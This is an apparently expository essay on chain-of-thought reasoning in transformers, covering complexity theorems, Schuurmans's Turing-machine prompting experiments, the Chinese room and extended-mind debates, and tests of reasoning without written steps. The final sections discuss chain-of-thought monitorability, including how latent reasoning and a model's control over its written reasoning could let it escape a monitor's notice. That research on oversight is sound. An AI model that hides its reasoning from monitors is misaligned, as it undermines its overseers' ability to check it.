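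To simulate a machine that reads its input once, the network has to look up the right part of the input at each step. A network that has written the order after the third shuffle needs to find the fourth shuffle in the list. It can count positions by averaging over them, but an average over i positions gives the fraction 1/i instead of i itself, and the fractions at two different positions have different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash:

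φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y), rescaled to length 1

Multiplying x and y by the same number doesn't change φ, so φ(q/i, 1/i) equals φ(q, 1) at every position i. The dot product of φ(q, 1) and φ(k, 1) reaches 1 only when q = k. Attention scores are dot products, so the head gives its highest score to the position whose number matches. Once the network has the previous order and the next shuffle, it needs only a fixed table to find the new order.

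A Turing machine also changes its tape, but a transformer can't change text it has already written. So for each change, the network writes down the machine's new state, the symbol it put on the tape and the direction it moved. Adding up the moves gives the machine's current position. To read the symbol there, the network uses attention to find the most recent record of a change at that position. The same construction works for universal machines, which run whatever program their input contains.

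### How many steps a problem needs

These constructions show that a certain number of steps is enough, but a better-designed network might need fewer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no general way to reduce the number of steps. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, the class CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)). So there are problems that some transformer can solve in about n^1.01 steps but that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to n.

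The proof doesn't rely on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Le and colleagues first combine the two-way comparison to Turing machines with the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time. This gives a very coarse separation, between t(n) and t(n)⁹ steps. They refine it by padding the end of the input with meaningless symbols. If going from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) steps gained nothing, then going from r(n)^(1+ε) to r(n)^(1+2ε) would gain nothing either, because padding turns the larger problem into a case of the smaller one. Repeating this argument would eventually contradict the coarse separation.

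This theorem doesn't identify any everyday problem that needs many steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are known. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives several for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. In this model, the number of steps needed to compute parity, the middle digit of a product or the median of a list grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. The number needed to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links grows at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

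Amiri and colleagues argue that a network of fixed depth can't compute parity if the number of tokens it writes grows more slowly than the input. They show that fixing a small share of the input bits can make every activation depend on only a few of the rest, however long the input is. Each written token then depends on a limited number of free bits, and fixing those fixes the token. With so few tokens, one could fix them all, including the answer, and still have free bits left over. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the fixed answer would be wrong for some inputs.

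Real transformers can average over many positions, which in principle lets them compute parity, medians and products without any written steps, so the bounds don't carry over to them directly. Amiri and colleagues defend their model on the grounds that many attention heads in trained language models do concentrate on a few positions. They leave open whether a more powerful model would allow shorter chains that a network could still learn. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, the school method takes about N² steps. They found a method using the Fourier transform that takes about N log N steps, which is still more than their lower bound.

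Trained networks often need to write more intermediate steps than theory requires. Amiri and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of up to 500 bits while writing the running parity only after every k-th bit, which worked for k up to about 3. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, did a similar experiment with the 60 orders of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Small networks got every answer right when they wrote every order, but did no better than guessing when they skipped any. This failure seems to come from training rather than a lack of capacity, since networks with the same number of layers learned to track about 30 shuffles in a single pass when their training included the correct order at every position.

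### Extra positions and extra layers

If a written step helps by sending a result back to the first layer, tokens fixed in advance, such as a row of dots, shouldn't help in the same way. The dots give the network more positions to compute at, but none of them depends on what the network has already computed. As He and colleagues put it, filler tokens add width and not depth. As long as the number of dots grows only polynomially with input length, the whole computation stays within TC⁰.

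In the hard-attention model, dots are a very poor substitute for written intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing parity with dots alone requires a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, whereas writing out parities takes only one step per bit. Dots also did little for the networks they trained. But the theory doesn't rule out that extra positions help with problems a network can solve in parallel, or with inputs short enough for its depth. So the benefit that Valmeekam and colleagues' maze networks got from irrelevant searches doesn't conflict with any of these theorems.

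As He and colleagues show, their limits apply equally to a network that feeds back a vector instead of a token, such as Zhu and colleagues' network. The computation can go beyond TC⁰ only if the number of these steps grows with the input.

Another way to gain serial depth is to add layers as inputs get longer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows that surprisingly few are needed. The example is again whether a path connects two points, which fixed-depth transformers can't decide for graphs of every size under standard conjectures. A network whose depth grows like the logarithm of the number of points can do it. As in the pairing of shuffles, each round doubles the length of the paths that the network can detect, and a round takes two layers. A transformer with d layers can solve the problem for any graph with up to

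2^((d − 20)/2)

points. That is 64 points for 32 layers, 1,024 for 40 and more than a million for 60. By comparison, the chain of thought that Merrill and Sabharwal construct for the same problem takes about n² written steps. A trained network can't grow new layers, but the construction mostly repeats the same ones, so software could run them more times on a longer input.

### Why written steps can make a task learnable

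A network may be deep enough for a problem and still not learn to solve it in one pass. In 2023 Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed that written steps help when training data show only local dependencies, meaning that each example connects only things that are closely related. Suppose that some texts say which district a street is in, and others say which bus company serves each district, but no text mentions a street and a bus company together. If the street matters only through its district, the probability of a company given a street is

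P(company | street) = Σ P(company | district) P(district | street), summed over districts

The network has practised both factors on the right of the equation, but never the quantity on the left. If it writes the district first, it can use what it has learned. The calculation is shallow enough for a single pass, but the network has had no training in doing it that way.

In 2024, Abbe and colleagues described a related obstacle, the globality barrier. *Reasoning about Reasoning* explains their measure, the globality degree, as the number of input tokens that a network must consider together before they correlate with the answer beyond what token counts reveal. Training strengthens small correlations, so it has nothing to start from if the network must combine many tokens to find any. The cups have this property when the shuffles are random and each amounts to an even number of swaps, because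 a few of the shuffles, or the token counts, give almost no information about the final order. Once the network writes the order after each shuffle, each new line depends only on the previous order and the next shuffle. Amiri and colleagues caution that the limits this theory implies are still largely conjectural outside special cases.

Amiri and colleagues rely on another explanation, from Hahn and Rofin (2024), based on sensitivity, which is how many single-bit changes to an input would change the answer. Parity is as sensitive as possible, because changing any bit changes the answer. To compute a function this sensitive, a transformer needs weights so finely tuned that small changes to them ruin its answers, and training rarely finds such weights for long inputs. In multiplication, the middle digits of the product are the most sensitive to changes in the numbers being multiplied. When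 Amiri and colleagues trained a network to multiply 12-digit numbers without written steps, its accuracy was much lower on the middle digits than at either end. Sensitivity is therefore a better explanation than circuit depth for why networks struggle with multiplication.

Written steps can therefore help in two ways, by adding serial depth when the network answers and by giving it easier things to learn. To try to separate these effects, Li and colleagues trained some networks to output the correct intermediate result at each position of the input without ever reading those results back, and trained others to write the results and read them. On shuffles of five objects, only the networks that read their own steps did well. The others mostly stayed around 20%, the accuracy of guessing one object out of five. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰, shallow networks did well on moderately long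 inputs even without reading anything back, though reading the steps still helped, especially on long inputs. The extra guidance in training therefore helped a lot with addition, a parallel problem, but little with the shuffles, a serial one.

A study by He and colleagues identified a case where a constant-depth solution exists but training fails to find it. The problem is equivalent to tracking a row of four cups, where each shuffle makes an even number of swaps, along with a dial that has five positions. After 128 moves, networks without written steps were right a quarter of the time, which is exactly the accuracy a network would get by working out whatever counting can reveal and guessing the rest.

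### What the theorems imply for a particular network

The first sense in which reasoning can be absent from a network is that the network cannot do it in one pass. For the shuffled cups, the theorems support a limited version of this claim. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, any network of fixed depth will fail on some list of shuffles once the lists are long enough. The theorems don't establish how often it fails or how long the lists must be.

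He and colleagues have largely answered the question of how often, for even shuffles of five cups. They use the fact that any list of shuffles can be disguised as a random one. Choose random shuffles h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replace each original shuffle gᵢ with the combination

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

where h⁻¹ means undoing h. Neighbouring terms cancel, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original result from the result of the disguised list. If a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, another shallow circuit could disguise a hard list in many ways, compare the answers and solve it. Under a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, then, a single pass does hardly better than guessing on average once the lists are long enough. Their small networks behaved accordingly. With written orders they solved every length up to 128, and when the experimenters replaced those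 orders with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Guessing among 60 orders gives 1.7%.

No theorem gives the length at which a particular network starts to fail. For any one length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table, so the theory's limits apply only as lengths grow. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks with two layers tracked about 8 shuffles in one pass, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Each doubling of the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of shuffles tracked. Large language models have many more layers, and the theory does not rule out that one could follow ten shuffles without writing intermediate steps.

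Failure on a short problem is therefore not evidence for the theorem. He and colleagues also described the puzzle in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Without a chain of thought, they scored at most 3% even on lists of four shuffles. They did just as badly on versions of the puzzle that constant-depth circuits can solve at every length. The models had evidently not learned to do the task in one pass, regardless of whether their depth allowed it. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) argues more generally that a model's failure at a task does not show that its architecture is incapable of it, and that a result about an architecture's capacity does not show what a trained model has learned.

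A proof that a suitable transformer exists doesn't require anyone to train its weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found an example of this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns to do. They studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that train a model to feed six vectors back into itself before it answers, instead of writing out its reasoning. Theoretical work had suggested that such a model could use the vectors to search many paths at once. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the experimenters removed all six vectors, whereas models that wrote their steps in words still needed between 47% and 98% of those steps.

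The vector models had nevertheless outscored models trained to answer immediately. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models that could answer with or without the vector steps, so both methods had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, the advantage of the extra steps shrank to 0.4 percentage points or less, but on arithmetic word problems, the models needed at least some of their vectors.

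## A network that runs a program it does not represent

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem describes a transformer that someone could build to imitate a Turing machine. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) instead used an existing language model, without changing its weights, and stored the tape in ordinary software. Given enough time and memory, this system can run any program. It is an unusually clear case of reasoning that the network never holds in full, because each call gives it only a tiny part of what the system is working on.

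### The machine and its prompts

A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. Schuurmans used a very small universal machine called U₁₅,₂, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Its tape starts with an encoded program and its data.

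Suppose the machine starts in state A, with its head over the first cell of a tape that contains 1001. Its first five steps are as follows.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A | 1001 |
| A | 0 | 0 | right | B | 1001 |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | C | 1011 |
| C | 1 | 0 | left | E | 1010 |
| E | 1 | 1 | left | D | 1010 |

Schuurmans had Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, work out each step. He wrote one prompt for each state. Every prompt begins with the same worked examples of assigning a value and following an if-then rule, and ends with the rule for that state. The rule for state A sets a default result (write 0, move right, go to B) and replaces it with another (write 1, move right, stay in A) if the symbol is 1.

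Before sending a prompt, the harness inserts the symbol under the head. If the head is over cell 42 and that cell holds 0, the condition in the prompt becomes "if 0==1". This is false, so the model should keep the first result and write

`op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`

The harness treats this line as three instructions. It selects the prompt for state B, writes 0 in cell 42, and adds 1 to the head's position. Then it sends the next prompt.

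Schuurmans restricted the harness to simple pattern matching and substitution, so that its processing could not account for the system's universality. The model alone isn't universal either, because a deterministic model that reads a limited length of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but state F has the same rule for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans set the model to always pick its most likely token, sent it all 29 prompts and confirmed that each answer was right. Since every step of every run uses one of these prompts, the check covers runs of any length. Thirteen of the 29 also appear with their answers among the worked examples, so the model could copy those answers.

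The model made mistakes easily. Schuurmans also tried other models that failed. He could not get reliable answers with if-then-else rules, so he used only if-then rules. A universal machine with six states and four symbols needed three conditions per state, which he could make work only by adding states.

### What the network receives

Suppose the tape holds a program for long multiplication and the numbers 343 and 822. The network receives prompts from a set of 29, and the set would be the same if the tape held a program for sorting names. No prompt contains the program, the numbers or the position of the head. A choice among 29 prompts carries less than five bits of information, far too little to convey a program.

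The network computes the same activations whenever it receives the same prompt. A researcher who recorded every activation in one call could not tell from them whether the system was multiplying or sorting. The sequence of calls depends on the program, but the network keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it never has access to that sequence.

If a probe finds no plan in this network, there is no need to suspect that it missed one, because information about the program never enters the network. The weights may well contain knowledge of multiplication, but these prompts don't require it. The network only needs to represent the condition, the two possible results and which of them applies. Its weights don't need to contain the rules of U₁₅,₂, since each prompt states the rule it requires.

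### Putting the tape in the text

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) considered the earlier result weaker than it could be, because the software that managed the memory did part of the work. They replaced the separate memory with a string of text and a modified way of generating it, which they call extended autoregressive decoding. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string, and its output goes at the far end instead of directly after those symbols. The reading window then moves forward by one symbol.

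A procedure of this kind is called a Lag system, and the logician Hao Wang showed in 1963 that such systems can be universal. If every rule just copies the first symbol to the end, the string rotates like a ring. Running a Turing machine on this ring requires each symbol to hold the contents of a tape cell. A symbol also holds the machine's state if the head is at that cell, and it may hold a marker that helps move the head.

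Each rule reads two neighbouring symbols and rewrites the left one, so moving a marker left is easy. When the right-hand symbol has the marker, the rule adds it to the left-hand one, and the next rule removes it from its old place.

Moving right is much harder, because no rule can pass anything to the right-hand symbol. The marker has to go almost all the way around the ring to the left. Schuurmans and colleagues use two moving markers, which they compare to the hands of a clock. Each time the fast marker goes around the ring, it pushes the slow marker one place to the left. A third marker stays at the starting point. When the slow marker reaches the cell just to the right of it, a rule can read both, and a final signal fixes the head in its new position. With n symbols in the string, a move to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and a move to the right takes

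n(n − 1)² + 3n

For a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

This construction turns U₁₅,₂ into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Of these rules, 2,011 add one symbol to the string. The other 16 add two, which gives the machine more tape when its head reaches the end. Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules into one long system prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google model, and checked that the model applied every rule correctly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans used a smaller system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They repeated the check on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, which has public weights, because Google had retired the earlier Gemini version.

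In both systems the network only has to look up a pair of symbols in a list. The 2024 paper describes the model as "unaided", which seems too strong, because software still has to store the string, move the window and put each output at the far end, and the string serves as a tape. The paper also proves that a 4-gram model, a table that chooses the next symbol from the previous three, could replace the network and run any Turing machine in this loop. The universality therefore comes mainly from the loop and is weak evidence about the particular network inside it.

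Lewandowski and colleagues found that even untrained networks could run the program. They left a network's weights random and trained two smaller networks around it, an encoder to turn symbols into its input and a decoder to turn its output back into symbols. They tried three types of network, each with 30 different sets of random weights, and every one could be made to follow all 1,857 rules once its activations had 64 dimensions. They conclude that training on text makes a model "programmable", meaning that people can direct it in ordinary language, but doesn't create its computational power. But random weights contain no information about the rules, so the encoder and decoder must have supplied it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the power of the loop than for any intrinsic ability of language models.

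### What this means for ordinary use

Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when a language model fails at reasoning, the cause is in principle the prompt, not a limit on what the model can compute. This holds only for a model in the extended loop, with unlimited text and as many calls as it needs. They acknowledge that computational complexity restricts what people can get from a model in practice. In an ordinary conversation, the context is limited and no one has loaded a program for the model to follow, so a model that can apply 1,857 rules one at a time may still get a multiplication wrong.

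Errors also accumulate. If a model got each step right 99.99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The universality experiments avoid this problem by removing all randomness and testing every possible step in advance. Nobody can test every possible step of open-ended reasoning, because almost every step has a different context.

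The experiments also don't show that networks lack an overall plan when they write a normal chain of thought. Schuurmans designed each prompt to contain one rule and one symbol. In ordinary generation, each pass has access to the whole question and everything the model has written so far, so the network has the information it would need to represent the entire method. The experiments prove that a system can carry out a procedure that its network never represents, but they don't measure how often this happens when nobody has arranged it.

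### The Chinese room

If this system multiplied 343 by 822, it would get the right answer even though no call to the network involved multiplication. Philosophers were arguing about who or what does the thinking in such an arrangement decades before large language models existed.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can't tell its characters from meaningless squiggles. He then receives more Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another. He follows the rules and sends out answers that convince people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

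The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions that Searle draws. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but can't make it understand. The broader one is that human minds are not computer-like information processing systems. Both depend on the claim that rules for manipulating symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning.

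The systems reply to Searle holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole system and do all the lookups in his head, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it. The system would then have no parts outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

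Some defenders of the systems reply think the man would then have two minds, or something like them, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. On this view, the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the other mind lacks understanding. Searle thought this idea was far-fetched and assumed the point in dispute, that running the right program is enough for understanding. The two sides have different intuitions about what understanding is, and the example doesn't give either side much reason to change its mind.

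The memorised version also shows that where a system stores its information is a separate question from whether it understands. While the rules are on paper, the man's brain needs to represent only the rule he is using. After he memorises them, someone who could decode his memories would find the whole set there, yet he understands no more Chinese than before. Schuurmans's experiment shows that one system's program is on the tape, but it does not settle Searle's question of whether such a system understands.

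### Otto's notebook

Searle asked whether a system of symbols and rules could have a mind, while Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, asked where a person's mind ends. They argued that the environment can be so active in a person's thinking that it is part of that thinking. Under their parity principle, something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job we would readily call cognitive inside the head.

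Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook. They count the notebook's entries as beliefs because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking. They also consider whether he must once have consciously accepted each entry.

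The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument, which is about beliefs, from another in the same paper about processing. According to the processing argument, a calculator that someone always carries and regularly uses may be part of the system with which they think. Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious. For a language model, a file in which it looks up facts is like Otto's notebook, while a program that does calculations for it is more like the calculator.

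The tape in Schuurmans's system easily passes the tests for Otto's notebook, since it is always available and the system acts on every symbol without checking. But without his notebook, Otto would still be a person with other beliefs and a desire to see the exhibition. The network has only its weights between calls and receives one rule during a call, so it's hard to see whose mind the tape would be extending.

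### Objections to the extended mind

*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects responses to Clark and Chalmers from critics and supporters. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the extended mind thesis rests on confusing coupling with constitution. A person can interact constantly with an object, and even depend on it, without it becoming part of their thinking. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

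Clark replies that the pencil is part of a larger system that thinks, and that nobody claims the pencil itself thinks, any more than a single neuron does. The coupling helps to show which parts belong to that system. This answers the joke but doesn't settle how much coupling is enough. Without some limit, a person's mind might include every website they have ever consulted.

Adams and Aizawa also propose a test for what counts as cognitive. They say thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it. Clark objects that people can think with conventional symbols. Someone who imagines overlapping circles to solve a logic problem is using a diagram whose meaning is a convention, and the imagining is surely part of their thinking. Adams and Aizawa can respond that some part of the process must have meaning of its own, even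 if not every part does. Whether anything in a language model meets this weaker condition is as disputed as Searle's argument.

Robert Rupert's objection is about what makes a good scientific explanation. In his view, cognition often depends on external objects but takes place inside the organism, so the notebook supports Otto's thinking without being part of it. This more modest view, usually called embedded cognition, can explain the same behaviour. Rupert also points out that human memory has features a notebook lacks. For example, people remember words better if they came up with the words themselves, and learning a new association can interfere with an old one. A science that treated notebooks and brains as the same kind of memory would lose these generalisations.

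Clark replies that parity concerns information's general role in guiding action, not such details. If a Martian's memory worked quite differently from ours, we would still call it memory. Rupert answers that a category broad enough to include brains, Martians and notebooks would explain very little about any of them.

Rupert's argument is stronger when applied to psychology, because psychologists want to know why human memory has its particular strengths and weaknesses. His view fits Otto well, since Otto's brain does most of the processing, but it fits Schuurmans's system less well. If the tape only supports the network's reasoning, then the only reasoning it supports is the choice between two results. One could consistently say that the system computes the product of 343 and 822 without any reasoning about multiplication, but the computation would then need another explanation.

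### Language models as inner speech

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, thinks asking whether a language model has a mind is usually the wrong question. A model trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, has no lasting memory of its past conversations, no stable goals and no senses that give it a single point of view. He suggests treating it as a model of one human faculty, language, that could help coordinate a larger system as inner speech does in people.

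Young children often talk to themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget regarded this as an immature form of conversation that children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought that it turns into whispering and then into silent speech, which still helps adults think. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoe uses the words to keep the steps in order and pay attention to the right thing. Buckner cites an experiment in which adults repeated distracting sentences while working out which way they were facing. They did worse when the task required them to combine the geometry of their surroundings with other information, which suggests that they normally use language to do this.

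Clark had already described several ways in which language could help a brain that works mainly by completing patterns. Words can label and store information, direct attention, coordinate plans, and provide symbols that a person can rearrange. Buckner connects these functions to an idea from Smolensky, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter on networks and paper. In 1988, Smolensky proposed that a network could run a slow, serial interpreter of linguistic rules on top of its fast pattern matching. Buckner thinks that language models make this feasible, since people already instruct them in ordinary sentences.

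One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. In a simulated task, a person asked it to move some blocks into bowls of a different colour. One module described the scene in words, a language model set a goal and named the next action, and another module reported whether the action had worked. All these messages went into a shared prompt, which the language model used to choose its next step. When the researchers made one block too heavy to lift and gave a hint about the problem, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

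Tree of Thoughts comes closer to Schuurmans's experiment. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 alone solved 7.3% of these puzzles. When a search program had the model propose steps and judge which were promising, and kept up to five options at a time, the success rate rose to 74%. The search program kept track of the alternatives, so no call to the model had to represent the whole search. But each call included part of the problem, unlike the 29 prompts for the Turing machine.

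These results show that a language model can do much more as part of a larger system than alone. They are weaker evidence that the model does for the system what inner speech does for a person, since a shared text could help for simpler reasons, such as keeping track of what has been tried. Buckner acknowledges that no existing system is as general as the one he proposes. His proposal also differs from Clark and Chalmers's example, in which Otto has a mind and extends it with a notebook. In Buckner's architecture, the language model is one of the resources, and any mind would belong to the whole system.

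### What an explanation has to include

Researchers can explain how such a system behaves without settling any of these disputes. Searle starts from the fact that the man needs the rules to produce his answers. Adams and Aizawa say that coupling isn't enough to make an object part of a mind, but they don't deny that it affects what a person does. Rupert holds that cognition depends heavily on its surroundings. All of them can accept that changing the address in Otto's notebook will send him to the wrong street.

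Suppose Schuurmans's system ran a multiplication program and gave 281,964 for 343 times 822, when the answer is 281,946. The network has already given the right output for all 29 prompts, so as long as the harness is working, the mistake must be in the program or the numbers on the tape. Someone who looked only at the network's activations would find that every step was correct and could not explain the wrong answer. If the network had instead given a wrong output for one of the 29 prompts, the error would affect every program that used that prompt, and correcting the tape would not fix it.

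A researcher has to examine the tape as well as the network to tell these two cases apart, much as Hutchins had to study the cockpit's cards and dials as well as the pilots. This is true whether the tape is part of a mind, a support for one, or neither.

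## How much reasoning current models do without writing

In Schuurmans's Turing machine, each prompt held too little information for the network to work ahead. An ordinary language model receives the whole question at once and may do some or all of the reasoning before it writes anything. Researchers measure how much it can do by making it answer without written steps.

### How to test a model that may not write

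In a no-CoT test, experimenters switch off any separate thinking mode, ask for only the answer, and usually limit the output to a few tokens. Several things can inflate the score.

A model may write some of its reasoning in the answer. If asked for 343 × 822, it might begin with "Since 343 × 800 is 274,400", and every later forward pass could then read that product from the text. A strict scorer counts such a reply as a failure or looks only at its first token. A long answer can help the model even if it contains no explanation, because the network has already written the first part when it computes the rest. Questions with a one-word answer mostly avoid this problem. Some commercial models also write thinking text that customers can't see, so experimenters have to exclude those models unless they can switch the hidden thinking off.

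The model may also have memorised the answer to a two-hop question, which is one that normally takes two steps to answer. For "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", the steps are from the tower to France and from France to Paris. A network can skip France and connect "Eiffel Tower" directly to "Paris" because the two appear together so often. A good two-hop test joins facts that texts rarely mention together, and has enough possible answers that guessing rarely succeeds.

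Early models did badly on such questions. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, found that GPT-3 models failed to combine two facts about 40% of the time even when they could recall each one separately, and larger models did no better. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled out memorised answers by training models on invented facts. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance at combining them without a chain of thought. This result may understate what models can do with ordinary knowledge, because facts added in a short extra round of training may be harder to combine than facts that appeared thousands of times in the original training data.

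In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether models can combine ordinary facts without writing out their reasoning. One two-hop question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to mention both facts, so the network probably has to find the number before it can find the element. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% of the two-hop ones. With four hops, every model he tested was at or near chance.

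Greenblatt had also measured mathematics, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He estimated how long skilled humans take on problems that a model solves half the time without writing. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 this was about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the trend is probably more reliable than the number of minutes. A problem that takes a person three minutes may also include a lot of routine work that a network can do in parallel, so the network may need fewer serial steps than the human time suggests.

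### Answering by choice of language

Another way to keep models from reasoning in their written answers is to have them convey the answer through something other than the content of the reply. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, used the language of the reply. A typical item tells the model to respond to an unrelated task in, say, Spanish if sound travels faster through solids than through gases, and in English if it travels faster through gases. The model has to answer the question about sound before it writes its first word, because that word is already in one of the two languages.

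The benchmark has 250 items in each of eight areas, including arithmetic, cause and effect, and what other people believe. Each item appears in two orders, for a total of 4,000. The items are in English but the correct reply is always in another language, so a model also has to override its tendency to reply in the language of the prompt. Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models, excluding reasoning models because their thinking text might have let them work out the language before replying. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest, with 74.7%, followed by xAI's Grok-2 with 67.2% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 65.6%. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

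The right answer on the main test is never English, so a model could score 100% by always picking the foreign language. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran a smaller version, with 800 items, in which English was always right, and models averaged 86.5%. A model that ignored the condition and chose the foreign language with some fixed probability *b* would score *b* on the main test and 1 − *b* on the reversed one, so its two scores would add up to 100%. GPT-4.5's scores would do so only if it had scored about 25% on the reversed test, far below the average, so the best models were evidently using the condition.

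The reversed test is less informative about weaker models. Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5% on the main test, well below the 50% expected from choosing between the two languages at random. Most of its mistakes must come from its tendency to reply in English, so the score is a poor measure of how well it reasons. The same tendency could help explain why some newer models scored lower than older ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54.2%) compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (61.4%).

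It is also hard to tell from a high score how many reasoning steps a model took. Many models could have read that sound travels faster through solids, and would then need only to recall that fact and make one choice. A separate test used 500 addition problems with gradually larger numbers. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4%, and its score fell by only 5.9% as the numbers grew, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 65.9%. GPT-4o mini also did well on the larger numbers, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect this was because it used a shortcut. The false result in each problem was about 20% too high or too low, so a model could often reject it with a rough estimate.

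Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the number of weights a model uses for each token matters more than its total size. The idea is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, which are mixture-of-experts models and so use only a fraction of their weights for each token, did worse than the largest dense models. But companies often don't publish the size of their models, and the paper wrongly gives Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, as another example of a mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 70B also did about as well as the 405B version.

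### What improves reasoning without writing

OpenAI has compared models whose construction it knows in detail. On 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at the company published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect the chain of thought. They use two indirect measures of how much a reader of the chain of thought might miss. One is no-CoT capability, and the other is how far a model can control what it writes in the chain of thought. According to the news site Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026.

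A better base model and some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

A base model is what comes out of the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Researchers judge it by its perplexity on text that they kept out of training. If the text has N tokens and the model gives the actual token at position i a probability pᵢ, then

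log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models, where lower values mean better predictions. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%. These gains are more significant than they look, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict and much of the remaining improvement has to come from the difficult ones.

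Learning to predict text better could plausibly teach a network to reason without writing, because authors leave out steps. A textbook may state a problem and give the result on the next line. To predict that result, the network has to work out the missing steps in its activations. On this explanation, the ability improves as prediction improves, even if nobody trains for it.

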